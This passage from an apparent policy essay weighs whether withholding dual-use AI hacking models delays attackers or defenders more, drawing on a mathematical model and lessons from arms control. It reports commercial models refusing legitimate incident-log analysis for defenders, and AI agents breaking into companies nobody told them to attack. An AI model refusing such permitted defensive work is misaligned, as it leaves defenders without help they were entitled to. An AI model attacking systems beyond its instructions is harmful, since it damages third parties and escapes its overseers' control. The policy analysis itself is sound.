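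The best open-weight models are also closer to the leading closed ones than they used to be. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in its internal tests of 2025. Open-weight models can be much cheaper too. At advertised prices, one long exercise attacking a practice network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

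If that gap persists, open-weight models would have time to catch up with today's leading closed models at least twice over before most of the SAFE AI Act came into force. Neither government can easily stop these models from spreading. American chip controls may slow the development of new Chinese models, but they cannot keep a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already built. China regulates public AI services at home but cannot recall copies held abroad.

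Open-weight models can also help defenders whom a restriction has shut out. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence private. In this case, displacement to an open-weight model made people safer, though nobody has compared how well the different models would have done.

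### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction protects people only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders, or if it stops enough casual misuse to make up the difference. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. A developer has already trained a dual-use AI and can choose among four policies:

- keep it on its own machines and control access;
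- give it to selected defenders first, then publish it;
- publish it at once with safeguards, which skilled users can remove;
- publish it with almost no safeguards.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, can look for a substitute by stealing an AI model, distilling one or using a foreign release. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but many lack the money or skill. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get and rarely find a substitute.

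Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently and at random, each at a constant rate. If a group's rate is λ per year, its members wait 1/λ years on average, and the chance that one is still without a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publishing the model at the start would therefore add, on average, this much usable capability at time *t*:

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's illustrative case, attackers wait just over a year on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 17 months (λ = 0.70). After one year of restriction, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still be without a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, the restriction is withholding more from the defenders.

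This does not mean that developers should publish. A weapon might help attackers far more than defenders, and publication would give opportunists almost the full value of the AI model because they had no other way to get it. Published parameters also can't be recalled, so Commey's model adds a penalty for irreversible harm. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7%.

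Those percentages are not probabilities, because Commey did not base the ranges on measurements. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 8%, and wider ones raised it to 32%. How the results varied with conditions is more informative. Controlled access came out ahead in only 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse was mildest, and in 38% where it was most severe. Controlled access also did better when sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

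A head start is useful only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5). With those figures, a head start as long as GPT-5.6's 13-day preview gives a typical defender about an 8% chance of finishing in time. Thirty days gives 18%, and a full year 70%. The real rates could be quite different, but a preview of two weeks probably does more to let officials and partners find problems in a model than to let hospitals repair their software.

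The assumptions leave out some important possibilities. They treat waiting times as independent, but a single leak could give every attacker a substitute on the same day. A substitute might also be good enough to find flaws but not to run a whole attack. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by months, but that lag does not measure how long a particular group waits, since a small clinic may take years to adopt a tool that is free to download.

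The action against Fable 5 fits one of Commey's special cases, in which a sophisticated attacker already has a substitute. By Anthropic's account, Kimi K2.7 already provided the skill that had alarmed the government. Withholding a model in such a case doesn't stop the attacker and deprives defenders of a tool, so only preventing casual misuse or irreversible harm could justify it. The 1990s encryption controls had much the same fault, since they left ordinary users without strong encryption while capable foreigners still got it. There was a better argument for restricting the stronger skills of Mythos 5, which its safeguards were meant to protect.

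### Agreements between governments

Governments could reduce this leakage if they agreed on the same limits. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) reviewed earlier limits on weapons and found that they work best when the weapon is not especially valuable, much as Sandberg found for bans in general. It also helps if the limit is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few countries have to join. Complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

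Early in the Second World War, for example, Britain and Germany bombed military targets but avoided each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in retaliation, and the restraint collapsed.

An agreement about AI for hacking would be at least as fragile. Intelligence agencies badly want the technology, and defenders use much of the same technology. Accidents are also likely, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have already broken into companies that nobody told them to attack. If an agent broke into a country's power company this way, the government might not believe it was a mistake. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would have better prospects, since it would need no exceptions and most states have already renounced the weapons.

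Rules agreed by the United States and China could cover most of the AI models that matter at present, because American companies make the leading closed models and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to some very complicated treaties partly because only the two of them had to agree. An agreement on chips and data centres could have the same advantage, but one on published models would have to cover everybody who had a copy.
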